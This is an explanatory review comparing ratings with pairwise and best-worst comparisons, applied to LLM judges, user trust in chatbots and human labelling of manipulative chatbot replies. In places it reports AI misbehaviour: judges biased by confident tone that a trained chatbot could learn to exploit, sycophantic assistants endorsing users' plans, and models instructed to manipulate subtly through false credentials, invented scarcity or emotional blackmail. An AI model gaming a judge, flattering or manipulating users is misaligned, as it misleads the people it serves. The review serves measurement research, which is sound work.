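If b, the preference for the text shown first, is 0.5 and the texts are equal, the first one wins 62% of the time. If the first text is better by 3 points, the same preference only raises its chance of winning from 95% to 97%. Showing each pair in both orders brings the average for equal texts back to 50%, but doubles the number of comparisons. Ratings avoid this problem because each prompt contains only one text.

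Order effects can ruin a ranking even when the individual answers look reasonable. Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, found that two of their 12 models, Olmo2-7B and Mistral-22B, chose the argument labelled B too often. These models still matched about 40% of the human choices, partly because people had also picked B in about 40% of the pairs. But the rankings calculated from the models' choices were almost uncorrelated with the human rankings. A model's choices can also form cycles, which no set of scores can reproduce.

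### Superficial cues

Showing a pair in both orders doesn't help when the model reacts to something in the text itself, such as its length or a confident tone. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, gave replies features that appeal to a model judge but have nothing to do with quality. This reversed the judge's preference in about 35% of cases when it compared two replies, but in only 9% when it gave each reply an absolute score.

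Comparing two replies cancels out a judge's severity, which affects both, but not the effect of a confident tone that only one of them has. When the replies are almost equally good, tone may be the clearest difference between them, and a judge that has to pick one may choose based on tone. In the Bradley-Terry model, a tone worth 1 point on the log-odds scale raises a reply's chance of beating an equally good one from 50% to 73%.

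Part of the gap between 35% and 9% may arise because a coarse rating scale hides some of the cue's influence, rather than because rating reduces that influence. A cue has to move a reply by a whole point to change its rating, whereas a much smaller shift can reverse a close comparison. Averaging over the probabilities would make ratings more sensitive to small differences, which could include the effects of superficial cues. Licht and colleagues did not test this.

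The danger is greatest when developers train a chatbot on a model's judgments, because the chatbot can learn to produce whatever the judge rewards. Tripathi and colleagues warn that such cues can raise the scores of worse replies and give misleading training signals. For example, if the judge favours confident replies, the chatbot would learn to sound confident even when it is wrong.

### Arguments about politics and other debates

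Judging the quality of an argument is harder than spotting a negative advertisement. Ocampo and colleagues tested how well language models judge argument quality, using 1,271 arguments on 20 debate topics. Crowd workers had compared 13,952 pairs of arguments on logic, persuasiveness and how far each argument helps to resolve a disagreement. The models judged each pair three times, and the researchers kept the majority answer.

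The best of the 12 models, Llama-70B with three examples in the prompt, matched 53% of the workers' answers (A, B or a tie), compared with 47% for always answering A. Its advantage was larger in the rankings. Scores from its choices had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the workers' scores, compared with 0.12 for always answering A. A model that is only slightly better than a crude guess on single pairs can still produce a useful ranking, because each argument appears in about 22 pairs and many of the errors cancel.

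Ocampo and colleagues describe the agreement on single pairs as moderate, based on a Cohen's kappa of 0.49. Kappa is supposed to correct for chance, so random answers should score about 0, but in their results random answers scored 0.29. The 0.49 therefore reflects weaker agreement than it appears to.

The models' answers were quite stable, changing in at most 7.75% of cases between runs. This is evidence of reliability but not of validity, since a model that always chose B would also be stable. The human standard is uncertain too, because only one worker judged each pair and nobody knows how often a second worker would have agreed. The study also had no rating task, so it can't show whether comparison was the better format for these models.

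### Ratings by newer models

*Validating Political Position Predictions of Arguments* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, all from the first half of 2025. The researchers asked 22 models to place arguments from the British television debate programme *Question Time* on a scale from 0 (left-wing) to 100 (right-wing), one argument at a time. They then compared the resulting ranking of 100 arguments with a ranking based on human comparisons of 934 pairs.

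Some people had to choose the more left-wing argument in each pair, and others the more right-wing one. The rankings from the two questions agreed closely, with an alpha of 0.89. This is a useful check, because people who misread the question or favour one answer would probably produce two different rankings. The models' agreement with the combined human ranking ranged from 0.52 to 0.80, and pooling the ratings of all 22 models gave 0.81. Pooling only the five models designed to reason before answering gave 0.80, so reasoning brought no clear benefit.

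The models' ratings matched much of the order that people had produced by comparing the arguments. The models did not make comparisons, so the study can't show whether they would have done better that way.

Robinson and colleagues also conclude that people find absolute judgments harder than comparisons, citing an alpha of only 0.31 on an earlier rating task. But that task asked a different question, whether an argument was political at all. The 0.31 also measures agreement between individuals, while 0.89 comes from comparing two rankings that each pool many people's choices. Even when comparing pairs, the three people who answered the same question all gave the same answer only about a quarter of the time.

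### Training a small model on human comparisons

Human comparisons can also be used to train a model that then rates texts by itself. Licht and colleagues trained three smaller models in the way developers train reward models. The model gives each text in a pair a score, and training adjusts it to make the workers' choice as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry formula:

loss = −log [1 / (1 + e^−(S_winner − S_loser))]

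The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the winner's score is 2 points higher, and 2.13 when it is 2 points lower. After training, the model can score a new text without comparing it with another text.

DeBERTa-v3-large was the best of the three. It has about a hundredth as many parameters as the largest models in the study. The table shows its rank correlations with the workers' scores.

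| Human comparisons used for training | Fear of immigration | Negativity | Grandstanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| 2,000 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| All available | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Best prompted model, no training | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.66 |

Trained on 1,000 to 2,000 comparisons, the small model matched or outperformed most of the prompted models. The gain was largest for grandstanding, perhaps because a short definition in a prompt doesn't fully convey what the workers meant by it. Training on comparisons also took less data than training on scores the researchers had calculated from the same comparisons. Comparisons can therefore still be a good way to collect human judgments, even if a model that applies those judgments later does better by rating.

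*textscale* (Ornstein, 2026) is a simpler method that doesn't require training a language model. It represents each text as a list of numbers (an embedding) that captures its meaning. It subtracts one list from the other for each compared pair, then finds the direction that best separates winners from losers across all the pairs. A text's score is its position along that direction.

Sarkar, Wu and colleagues (2025) also had a language model make the comparisons in *PairScale*, to track political attitudes in two Reddit communities from 2016 to 2022. They checked the model's steps against human judgments, but Licht and colleagues point out that studies of this kind often lack a proper comparison with ratings.

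Licht and colleagues used short English texts about American politics, and the results may differ for long conversations or other languages. A model trained on workers' judgments also learns their mistakes. If workers choose hostile answers when asked about fear, the model will learn to score hostility, and its high correlation with their scores will not reveal the error.

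## Trustworthy faces and trusted chatbots

A person can look trustworthy to a stranger, win the trust of someone they talk to, or get that person to act on their advice, and any of these can happen without the others. The best experiment comparing rating with best-worst scaling on trust used photographs of faces, so it covers only the first. Researchers who study chatbots usually want to know about the other two.

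### Trustworthiness judged both ways

*Best-worst scaling improves measurement of first impressions* (Burton et al., 2019) reports three studies with online workers in the United States. In the first, 389 people judged how attractive 30 men's faces were. They rated each face from 1 to 9 and picked the most and least attractive face in each of 30 sets of five. Finally, they ranked six groups of three faces. Their best-worst scores predicted the rankings better than their ratings did in all six groups.

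This test favours best-worst scaling, because ranking three faces is itself a form of comparison, as Burton and colleagues acknowledge. In their other two studies, they instead checked whether people gave the same answers a few days later, with different people using each format. The second study measured distinctiveness, or how much a face would stand out in a crowd. People's scores from the two sessions had an average correlation of 0.66 for best-worst scaling and 0.53 for ratings.

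The third study was about the trustworthiness of 31 faces from an internet image search, so the faces varied in lighting, camera angle and expression. One group of 107 people rated each face from 1 (not at all trustworthy) to 9 (very trustworthy). Another group of 95 saw 31 sets of six faces and picked the most and least trustworthy in each. Every face appeared in six sets, and every pair of faces appeared together exactly once. Both groups repeated their task about four days later.

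People were again more consistent with themselves when they used best-worst scaling (0.76, compared with 0.63 for ratings). But when Burton and colleagues pooled everyone's answers, the two formats put the faces in almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.98. The pooled scores were also nearly equally reliable unless there were very few raters:

| Number of raters | Group reliability, best-worst | Group reliability, ratings |
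|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| 20 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 122 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

### Why one person's scores gain more than a group average

The group figures also show how far people agree with one another. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a reliability of 0.82 with eight raters means that two people's best-worst scores for the same faces correlate at only about 0.37. For ratings, the figure is about 0.30. People therefore agree with themselves a few days later much more than they agree with anyone else. This makes it possible to divide the spread in one person's scores roughly into three parts:

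| Part of the spread in one person's scores | Best-worst | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Shared with other people | 37% | 30% |
| Personal, but stable over four days | 39% | 33% |
| Changes from one session to the next | 24% | 37% |

Best-worst scaling reduces the unstable part by about a third, which is a large gain for anyone studying individuals, such as a psychologist who wants to know whether a patient sees trustworthiness differently from other people.

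Best-worst scaling helps a group average much less than it helps one person's scores, because one person's random changes already cancel out another's. Averaging also cancels out personal tastes, which best-worst scaling does not reduce. With eight raters, the unshared part of each person's scores counts for only an eighth as much. Ten or eleven people using the rating scale would do about as well as eight making best-worst choices.

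Most studies of chatbot replies average over several raters, so they will probably get the smaller gain, while a study that follows one user's trust in an assistant from week to week could get the larger one.

### More information from each answer

The two groups gave the same number of responses, but picking the best and worst of six faces gave more information than rating each face once. Each best-and-worst choice settles the order of nine of the 15 pairs in its set, which adds up to 279 of the 465 possible pairs over 31 sets.

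Asking people to rate each face twice might have closed the gap. By the Spearman-Brown formula, two ratings per face would raise a consistency of 0.63 to about 0.77, as long as people didn't just remember their first answer. It is unclear whether this would take longer than the best-worst task, because Burton and colleagues' figure of about seven minutes per session covers both formats.

Like other comparisons, best-worst choices can't show whether a participant finds most of the 31 faces trustworthy or hardly any. Burton and colleagues suggest adding an anchor question about how trustworthy a person would have to look before the participant would lend them money.

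### Consistent impressions can still be wrong

Foo, Sutherland and colleagues (2022), in *Accuracy in Facial Trustworthiness Impressions*, pooled earlier studies and found a correlation of 0.14 between how trustworthy a face looks and how trustworthy the person is. They also found an effect of 0.27 for how accurately individual perceivers judge trustworthiness. Both figures were above chance, but Foo and colleagues think such modest accuracy is unlikely to be of practical use.

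More reliable scores would barely change this. If ratings from eight people correlated at 0.14 with actual trustworthiness, the increase in reliability from 0.78 to 0.82 would raise the correlation to about 0.144. Agreement between people doesn't guarantee accuracy. *Accuracy and consensus in judgments of trustworthiness from faces* (Rule et al., 2013) found that people largely agreed on which students looked trustworthy, but their judgments were unrelated to which students had cheated.

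*Men's Sexual Faithfulness Judgments May Contain a Kernel of Truth* (Leivers, Simmons and Rhodes, 2015) did find that comparison was more accurate than rating. Men saw photographs of 34 women who had reported in confidence whether they had ever been unfaithful to a partner. The men's ratings of faithfulness were unrelated to these reports (a correlation of −0.08 for faces). When the men had to choose the more faithful of two women, they were right 55% of the time, slightly but significantly more often than chance. A second group of men, who judged faces only, also did better than chance.

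This is weak evidence for comparison as a format. Each pair contained one woman who reported no infidelity and one who reported at least two instances, so the choices left out the harder distinctions. Success also varied greatly between the 17 pairs, from 29% to 86% for faces. The average for faces across pairs was not significantly above chance, so the result might not hold for other women. A fairer test would derive the same 17 choices from the men's ratings, as Benton and Gallacher did with essay marks, and check whether the actual choices were still more accurate.

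### Physical strength, where the main gain was speed

Physical strength, unlike trustworthiness, is easy to measure. Clark, Howard and colleagues (2018), in *Why rate when you could compare?*, photographed 82 men in their underwear, blurred their heads and measured their grip strength. In a laboratory, 56 students rated each of the 82 men from 1 to 7 on how strong he looked. They also chose the stronger man in 82 pairs, with each man appearing in two pairs.

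Clark and colleagues turned the choices into scores with a version of Elo, the chess rating system. A man's score rises when a student picks him, and rises more if the other man had a higher score. The results were almost identical to Bradley-Terry scores, with a correlation above 0.999.

The paired scores and the ratings correlated at 0.96, and at 0.97 when 96 online workers repeated the task. In the laboratory, the paired scores correlated with grip strength at 0.44 and the ratings at 0.40. With only 82 men, a difference this small could be due to chance. Clark and colleagues suggest that comparison needs only half as many raters, because the choices of 28 students predicted grip strength as well as the ratings of all 56 (0.41 and 0.40). But the ratings of 28 students correlated with grip strength at 0.37, so doubling the number of raters added only 0.03.

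The clearest gain from paired comparisons was speed. Students took 0.64 seconds to choose between two men and 1.00 second to give a rating, but timing began only after they had looked at the photographs for two seconds. With those two seconds included, a comparison took about 2.6 seconds and a rating 3.0, a saving of 12%.

Comparison probably improved the scores so little because people already agree on who looks strong. The students' ratings imply a correlation of about 0.52 between any two raters, compared with about 0.30 for how trustworthy a face looks. This fits the results for words and tweets, where comparison helped most with properties that people found hard to judge.

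### Perceived trustworthiness, induced trust and reliance

Researchers studying faces measured perceived trustworthiness, which is how trustworthy each person looked to someone who had never met them. An outside rater can judge this for a chatbot too, by reading a transcript. But the person who had the conversation also ends up with some degree of trust in the chatbot. We can call this state of the user induced trust. Reliance is different from both, because it means acting on the chatbot's advice.

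*Trust and Reliance in XAI*, a 2022 paper on AI systems that explain their decisions, follows the researchers Lee and See in defining trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. Other papers use the words less consistently. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) uses "demonstrated trust" for users' behaviour, such as reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses the same term for how well the system performs, so two studies of "demonstrated trust" may have measured different things.

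Suppose an anxious user asks two assistants whether a mole on their arm is dangerous. One admits that it can't tell from a description and recommends seeing a doctor. The other warmly reassures the user that most moles are harmless. An outside rater who compares the transcripts may find the first assistant more trustworthy because it admitted its limits, while the user may trust the second more. Neither is mistaken, because the rater judged the assistants' conduct and the user reported their own attitude.

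Asking the rater to predict which assistant the user trusted more would not solve the problem. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that a record of a conversation shows what the user wrote next but reveals little about what they privately believed or later decided. To measure induced trust, researchers have to ask users themselves.

Users' trust also poorly predicts whether they follow advice. In an experiment from *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who got feedback on an unhelpful assistant's advice rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet followed its advice on 61% of the final trials. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) found a similar gap in interviews with students, who distrusted AI because it invented facts and was weak at mathematics, but relied on it heavily and found it socially easier to turn to than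 human experts.

The relationship can even change direction within the same study. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), people checked facts with an AI system's help. Across all participants, trust and agreement with the AI's advice had a correlation of 0.43. But different groups received different kinds of explanation, and within those groups the correlations were negative, from −0.17 to −0.35. This can happen if some versions of the system raise both trust and agreement for everyone who uses them. The overall correlation then reflects differences between the versions and doesn't show whether a more trusting user of any one version is more likely to follow its advice.

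### Comparing two assistants in the same person

If each person tries two assistants and says which they trust more, their general tendency to trust technology cancels out, as a strict rater's severity does. The answer measures the difference in how much trust the two assistants induce.

Asking only which style of advice people trust more can hide differences in why they trust each one. In *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), people judged financial advice written in the style of an AI or of an online community. They rated the community style higher on the message itself and on safety, but they thought its source knew less. These differences largely offset each other, so overall trust in the two styles was about the same.

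A bigger problem is carry-over: using the first assistant can change how much someone trusts the second. After ten minutes with a flattering assistant, a user may find a blunt one cold. If the first assistant invented a fact, the user may become suspicious of the second, however accurate it is. Leivers and colleagues used separate groups of men to rate faithfulness, trustworthiness and attractiveness, partly to avoid carry-over.

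Researchers usually have half the participants start with assistant A and half with B, but this removes only part of the problem. Let T_A and T_B be the trust each assistant would earn by itself, and o a general advantage for whichever comes second. Let c_A be the effect that using A first has on trust in B, and c_B the effect that using B first has on trust in A. The measured difference, trust in B minus trust in A, is then:

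A first: (T_B − T_A) + o + c_A

B first: (T_B − T_A) − o − c_B

Average of the two orders: (T_B − T_A) + (c_A − c_B) / 2

The general advantage o cancels out, but carry-over cancels only if c_A and c_B are equal. Suppose users who tried only one assistant would trust the blunt assistant B half a point less than the flattering assistant A. If using A first lowers trust in B by 0.4 points, and using B first raises trust in A by 0.2, the measured difference is −0.5 + (−0.4 − 0.2)/2, or −0.8. The contrast between the assistants makes the gap look 60% larger than it is.

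Carry-over can also shrink a gap. If users would trust B one point more than A, but A's mistakes make them wary of chatbots in general and lower their trust in B by 0.6, the measured difference falls to 0.7. Adding participants would not reduce the error in either case.

Researchers can check for carry-over by asking users to rate each assistant immediately after using it. First-round ratings can't contain carry-over, so researchers can compare the two halves of the sample, which started with different assistants, and see whether the gap between the assistants is the same in the second round. This check needs many participants because it compares separate groups. If a person's trust in one assistant correlates at 0.5 with their trust in the other, comparing separate groups takes four times as many people as comparing both assistants within each person.

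### Users trusted a less flattering assistant less

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, avoided carry-over by giving each person only one assistant. They randomly assigned 200 people in the United States to one of four versions of the same language model, GPT-5.4-mini. One had instructions to put accuracy ahead of agreement and to hold its position under pressure. Two had instructions to be agreeable, one mildly and the other to the point of never saying the user was wrong. The fourth had no special instructions.

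Each participant discussed three topics with their assistant, including a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. After each discussion, they rated their agreement with the statement "I trusted the information and reasoning provided by the LLM". Ratings averaged 3.73 out of 5 for the accuracy-first assistant and 4.26 for the ordinary one. After Naveed and Fain adjusted for topic and participants' initial views, the gap was 0.52 points (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.78).

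In a separate test, a simulated user kept pushing each assistant toward a wrong answer. The accuracy-first assistant finished with the right answer 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the ordinary assistant and 9% for the most agreeable one. Participants never saw this test, so the study doesn't show that they knowingly preferred a less accurate assistant.

The reason for the lower trust is also uncertain. The accuracy-first assistant was instructed to be brief and leave out unnecessary praise, while the agreeable ones were instructed to be warm. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that users may have reacted to the tone rather than the disagreement. Testing a blunt assistant that agreed with users and a warm one that disagreed would help separate the effects of tone and disagreement.

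Making the assistant more agreeable than usual did not significantly increase trust. This may be because the ordinary model already agreed with users often, or because an average trust rating of 4.26 on a 5-point scale left little room for an increase, a limit that a paired comparison would not have.

Lower trust did not clearly make people less open to persuasion. Participants changed their opinion rating in 36% of discussions with the accuracy-first assistant and in 38% with the ordinary one. But they lost confidence in their own opinion in 14% of discussions with the accuracy-first assistant, compared with 4% with the ordinary one, a difference the trust question alone would not have shown.

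### More trust in AI advice, but similar donations

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) measured both trust and a decision about real money. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, discuss it with another participant, or decide without advice. People in the two advice groups first stated how much they planned to give. The final sample was 572 people, including those who acted as advisers.

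Participants then rated their adviser on honesty, competence, loyalty and whether it consistently gave its best answer. The AI averaged 5.64 out of 7 and the human advisers 4.35, a difference of 0.92 standard deviations. Yet there were no statistically significant differences between average donations after AI advice (£25.80), human advice (£28.30) and no advice (£30.40). The evidence that advice had no effect was only weak to moderate, so a small effect remains possible.

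Each participant rated only one adviser, so the "preference" in the title is a difference between the ratings of two groups, one with an AI adviser and one with a human adviser. The human advisers were other participants, who wrote an average of 65 words per conversation, while the AI wrote 525. A professional adviser might have done much better. Only 64% of the people with a human adviser believed they were talking to a human, but the gap in trust remained when Maier and colleagues looked only at those who believed it.

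The similar donations don't show that participants ignored the advice. When advisers suggested an amount, the AI's average suggestion was £36.70 and the humans' was £35.90. Even if everyone had followed these suggestions exactly, donations in the two groups would have been almost the same. To see how much people relied on the advice, a researcher has to look at how far each person moved towards it. One common measure is the weight of advice:

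weight of advice = (final decision − initial plan) / (advice − initial plan)

If someone plans to give £20, hears a suggestion of £40 and gives £25, the weight is 5/20, or 0.25. A weight of 0 means they ignored the advice, and 1 means they followed it completely.

The formula fails when the adviser suggests what the person already planned, because the denominator is zero. An observer then can't tell whether the person followed the advice or would have done the same without it. This is a serious problem in studies of sycophantic assistants, which tend to endorse users' plans. In Maier and colleagues' transcripts, 87% of the AI advisers affirmed the participant's plan, compared with 47% of the human advisers. Someone may trust such an assistant a great deal but have few chances to show it by changing their mind.

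### What to check a comparison of trust against

Clark and colleagues could check their scores against measured grip strength. A chatbot's accuracy can't serve as the same kind of check on trust scores, because it bears on whether users are right to trust the chatbot rather than whether they do. People can sincerely trust an assistant that is usually wrong, and a valid measure of induced trust should record that trust.

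Accuracy is still useful if researchers control it. According to *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, the most common approach is to change how trustworthy a system is and see whether users' reported trust changes with it. If users see an assistant make obvious mistakes and still say they trust it as much as one that made none, the trust question may be measuring something else, such as how friendly the assistant seemed.

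Other ratings from the same users are a weaker check on a new measure of trust. In Maier and colleagues' study, ratings of the AI's trustworthiness correlated at 0.80 with ratings of its rationality and 0.76 with ratings of its advice. With correlations this high, all three ratings may largely reflect one general impression of the adviser. A new measure could agree closely with all three and still measure only whether people liked the assistant.

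Checking one comparison against another has the same weakness as Burton and colleagues' first study. If users say they trust assistant A more than assistant B and then choose A for their next task, the two answers may agree partly because both are choices between the same two assistants. The choice is more informative when it has real consequences. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) studies how people select among several AI advisers, and a version with such consequences would show which adviser they are willing to depend on.

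The best way to check whether a comparison measures trust is probably to observe behaviour in a task where trusting the assistant carries a risk. *Trustworthy FinAInce* recommends recording whether users accept, reject or verify the advice. For example, participants could use two assistants, say which one they trust more, and then earn money by answering further questions with each assistant's help. They could pay a small fee to check any answer before submitting it. Both assistants would have to be equally easy to use, and some of their advice would have to contradict what participants already believed. If the comparison measures trust, participants should pay for checks more often when using the assistant they trust less, even when they found it more pleasant to talk to.

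## Chatbot replies judged for manipulation

Users can report how much they trust a chatbot, but they can't reliably report whether it manipulated them, because manipulation works best on people who don't notice it. Researchers therefore usually ask outside raters to judge how manipulative a chatbot's replies are.

### Why manipulation is hard to label

Most definitions of manipulation depend on what the chatbot was trying to achieve or whether it hid that aim, which a rater has to guess because the reply may not show it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulation as influencing a decision by deliberately getting around or weakening a person's capacity to reason. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) defines it as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in people's beliefs, desires or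 emotions.

Eshuijs, Chaudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *But what is your honest answer?* that a reply can be accurate and still manipulative. Suppose that most people who cancel a subscription regret it within a week. One chatbot might mention this because the user asked how other customers felt. Another might mention it, and leave out that the regret soon passes, because the company secretly told it to stop people cancelling. Raters who saw only the statement about regret could not tell which chatbot was being manipulative.

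Researchers can partly get around the problem of unknown intent by instructing a model to manipulate. They then know the aim behind the reply, but not how well the model carried it out.

A reply's manipulation score can't stand in for a measure of its effect on users. Shen and colleagues had 1,035 people discuss everyday decisions, such as whether to start investing, with an AI assistant. Most versions of the assistant had a hidden aim. Participants rated a related belief before and after the conversation, and scores from four existing methods of detecting manipulation and persuasion did not track how much those beliefs changed. In experiments with 10,101 people, Akbulut and colleagues also found that how often a model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict its influence. These results don't show that the labels were wrong, because a reply can be manipulative without succeeding.

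### Picking the most and least manipulative of three replies

Eshuijs and colleagues used a form of best-worst scaling to test whether people can recognise subtle manipulation. They had a language model write 520 user questions, 40 for each of 13 kinds of manipulation, such as false credentials, invented scarcity and cherry-picked evidence. A small model, Gemma-2-2B, then answered each question twice, first plainly and then with an extra instruction to manipulate the user subtly (the provoked reply). To suggest false credentials, for example, it had to hint at expertise by using technical terms, without claiming a qualification.

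The researchers also produced a more honest alternative to the provoked reply. They used a single example to learn a direction in the model's internal activity that makes honest answers more likely, then shifted the activity in that direction.

The human study used ten questions from each kind of manipulation, 130 in all. For each question, three online annotators read the three replies in random order and picked the most and least manipulative. These two choices rank all three replies, so each annotator in effect made three paired comparisons per question.

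Eshuijs and colleagues dropped four kinds of manipulation after a model judge gave inconsistent results for them. One was the false dichotomy. The provoked replies were meant to present two options as the only ones, but the plain replies often did this too.

In the remaining nine kinds, the majority of annotators ranked the provoked reply as more manipulative than the plain one on 83 of 90 questions (92%), and as more manipulative than the honest alternative on 80. Dropping the other kinds raised these figures somewhat, because they were also among those where people had most trouble telling provoked replies from plain ones.

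Individual annotators, however, agreed poorly. Krippendorff's alpha for the full ranking was only 0.23 for the nine kinds and 0.20 for all 13.

### How a large majority can hide poor agreement

The explanation is easiest to see with just two replies, the provoked one and the plain one. Across all 13 kinds, 72% of individual choices put the provoked reply higher. Suppose every annotator has a 72% chance of making that choice, whatever the question. Two annotators will then both choose the provoked reply 52% of the time and both choose the plain one 8% of the time:

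chance agreement = 0.72² + 0.28² ≈ 0.60

The real annotators agreed 59% of the time, so alpha comes out at roughly zero:

alpha ≈ 1 − (1 − 0.59) / (1 − 0.60) ≈ −0.02

The same 72% could have come from annotators who agreed perfectly. The table compares two imaginary groups of three annotators:

| | Same 72% chance on every question | Complete agreement on every question |
|---|---|---|
| Choices that put the provoked reply higher | 72% | 72% |
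| Agreement between two annotators | 60% | 100% |
| Alpha | 0 | 1 |
| Questions with a majority for the provoked reply | 81% | 72% |

The real annotators look like the first group. That group also produces the larger majority, because combining three votes amplifies a general tendency even when the annotators share no view about particular questions.

In the nine retained kinds, annotators ranked the provoked reply higher in 77% of choices. If three annotators each did so at that rate, independently of one another, a majority would favor the provoked reply on about 87% of questions. The observed figure of 92% is not clearly higher than this, because with 90 questions chance typically moves the result by about four percentage points. Eshuijs and colleagues also reproduced their observed majority in a simulation with independent annotators.

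The alpha for the full ranking is higher, at 0.23, probably because it counts the general tendency to rank the provoked reply above the other two as agreement. If alpha was calculated from the rank of each reply, and the provoked reply beat each of the other two in 77% of choices, alpha would be about 0.22 even if annotators agreed on nothing else.

The data therefore support the claim that annotators, on average, found replies written under an instruction to manipulate more manipulative than plain ones, but they don't support labelling individual replies. If two of three annotators picked the plain reply as more manipulative, it may really be so, or the votes may have split that way by chance. A company could use such data to check whether a new instruction makes its chatbot more manipulative, but it should not train a detector on the individual labels as if they were all correct.

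More annotators per question would help only if people share some view of the individual replies. There are signs that they do, since the annotators' majority choice matched a model judge's on 84% of the questions without a tie, compared with the 77% expected by chance. Some of this agreement may come from differences between kinds of manipulation, because the kinds that people found hard to detect tended to be hard for the model too.

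It is also unclear how much the annotators were judging manipulation itself. They rated the provoked replies 2.6 out of 5 for correctness on average, against 3.6 for the plain replies and 3.7 for the honest alternatives. The instructions told them to look for the reply that was more biased and dishonest and less objective, so some may have picked the worst answer rather than the most manipulative one. A test of accurate but manipulative replies would need all three kinds of reply to be equally correct.

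### When almost all the answers are the same

Lopsided answers affect every agreement statistic that corrects for chance in this way, whatever the format. In an extreme case from *PairPref* (2026), a study of when chatbots should use what they remember about a user, two annotators checked 200 pairs of situations. One accepted all of them and the other accepted 199. They agreed 99.5% of the time, yet Cohen's kappa was 0, because with so few rejections chance alone would give the same agreement.

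One task can have higher raw agreement than another but a lower kappa. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), which examines persuasion and deception between AI agents, two annotators agreed on 68% of questions about the tactics in a conversation, with a kappa of 0.27. They agreed 76% of the time on whether a model had identified specific tactics correctly, but kappa was only 0.14. From these figures, chance agreement works out to about 56% for the first task and 72% for the second.

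Some researchers prefer Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently from alpha and stays higher when most answers are the same. *ChatbotManip* (Contro, Deol and colleagues, 2025) reports both statistics for the same ratings. About 80% of its conversations came from models instructed to manipulate. For whether the chatbot was manipulative at all, alpha was 0.61 and AC1 was 0.80. For emotional blackmail, alpha was 0.24, which suggests weak agreement, but AC1 was 0.76, which suggests strong agreement.

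A higher coefficient doesn't make individual labels more trustworthy. For two options, AC1 takes chance agreement to be twice the product of their shares. Applied to the annotators in Eshuijs and colleagues' study, this gives

chance agreement = 2 · 0.72 · 0.28 ≈ 0.40

AC1 ≈ (0.59 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) ≈ 0.31

Annotators who put the provoked reply higher 72% of the time, regardless of the question, would have an AC1 of 0.32. The choice of statistic should therefore depend on the claim. AC1 counts a shared general tendency as agreement, while alpha measures whether annotators agree on the exceptions. Publishing the split of answers and the raw agreement with either statistic lets readers check both.

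### Ratings and yes-or-no labels

In *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026), 14 annotators judged 1,680 conversations one at a time, each between a simulated user and one of six language models. They scored each conversation from 0 to 10 on 15 strategies, such as flattery, false urgency and emotional blackmail, for a possible total of 150. They could also consider the reasoning that the model wrote before each reply, which the simulated user did not see. This gave them more evidence of hidden intent than an ordinary transcript would.

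Their totals still differed enormously. Some annotators used a range from 0 to 120, and even people who judged the same conversations had different scoring habits. Yue and colleagues therefore rescaled each annotator's scores:

rescaled score = (score − annotator's average) / annotator's standard deviation

If one annotator averages 80 with a standard deviation of 20, and another averages 20 with a standard deviation of 10, a total of 100 from the first and 30 from the second both rescale to 1. Rescaling is reasonable here because every annotator judged the same mix of models and situations. If one of them had received only mild conversations, rescaling would have hidden how mild they were.

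After rescaling, a score of 0 means average for that annotator, so the ratings also lose their zero point, which was their main advantage over paired comparisons.

After rescaling, the human scores had a correlation of 0.46 with those of a model judge. Yue and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the judge is reliable. The correlation is certainly not due to chance, but the two sets of scores share only about 21% of their variation. The correlation also doesn't show how well the human annotators agreed with one another.

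The model's own scores depended heavily on the threshold for manipulation in its prompt. The prompt allowed one extra sympathetic sentence to count as manipulation if the chatbot had planned it, and included a warning not to give zeros lightly. A higher threshold would probably have lowered every total and might have changed the order of the chatbots.

Yes-or-no questions are simpler, but raters must still decide where manipulation begins. For *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025), Khanna, Seth and colleagues had five students label 220 conversations from the reality television series *Survivor*. The students first said whether a conversation contained any manipulation and, if so, chose from 11 techniques. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for several raters, was 0.43 over 12 labels (the 11 techniques and "not manipulative"), so it doesn't show how well the students agreed on the yes-or-no question alone.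 *MentalManip* (2024), an earlier study of film dialogues, reports a kappa of 0.60 for that question.

The figures look easy to rank, but they measure different things:

| Study | Material | Judgment | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eshuijs and colleagues | Three chatbot replies to one question | Most and least manipulative | Alpha 0.23 |
| Khanna and colleagues | Reality television | 12 labels | Fleiss' kappa 0.43 |
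| Yue and colleagues | Chatbot conversations | 15 scores from 0 to 10 | Correlation with a model 0.46 |
| *MentalManip* | Film dialogues | Yes or no | Fleiss' kappa 0.60 |
| Contro and colleagues | Chatbot conversations | 7-point scale | Alpha 0.61 |

This table doesn't show that rating works better than comparison, because the tasks differed in difficulty. Contro and colleagues' set included many easy distinctions. Annotators found manipulation in 84% of the conversations where the model had instructions to manipulate, but in only 10% of those where it had instructions to be helpful. People agree more when the items are very different. Eshuijs and colleagues asked for a harder distinction, between replies to the same question, and tried to keep the manipulation subtle.

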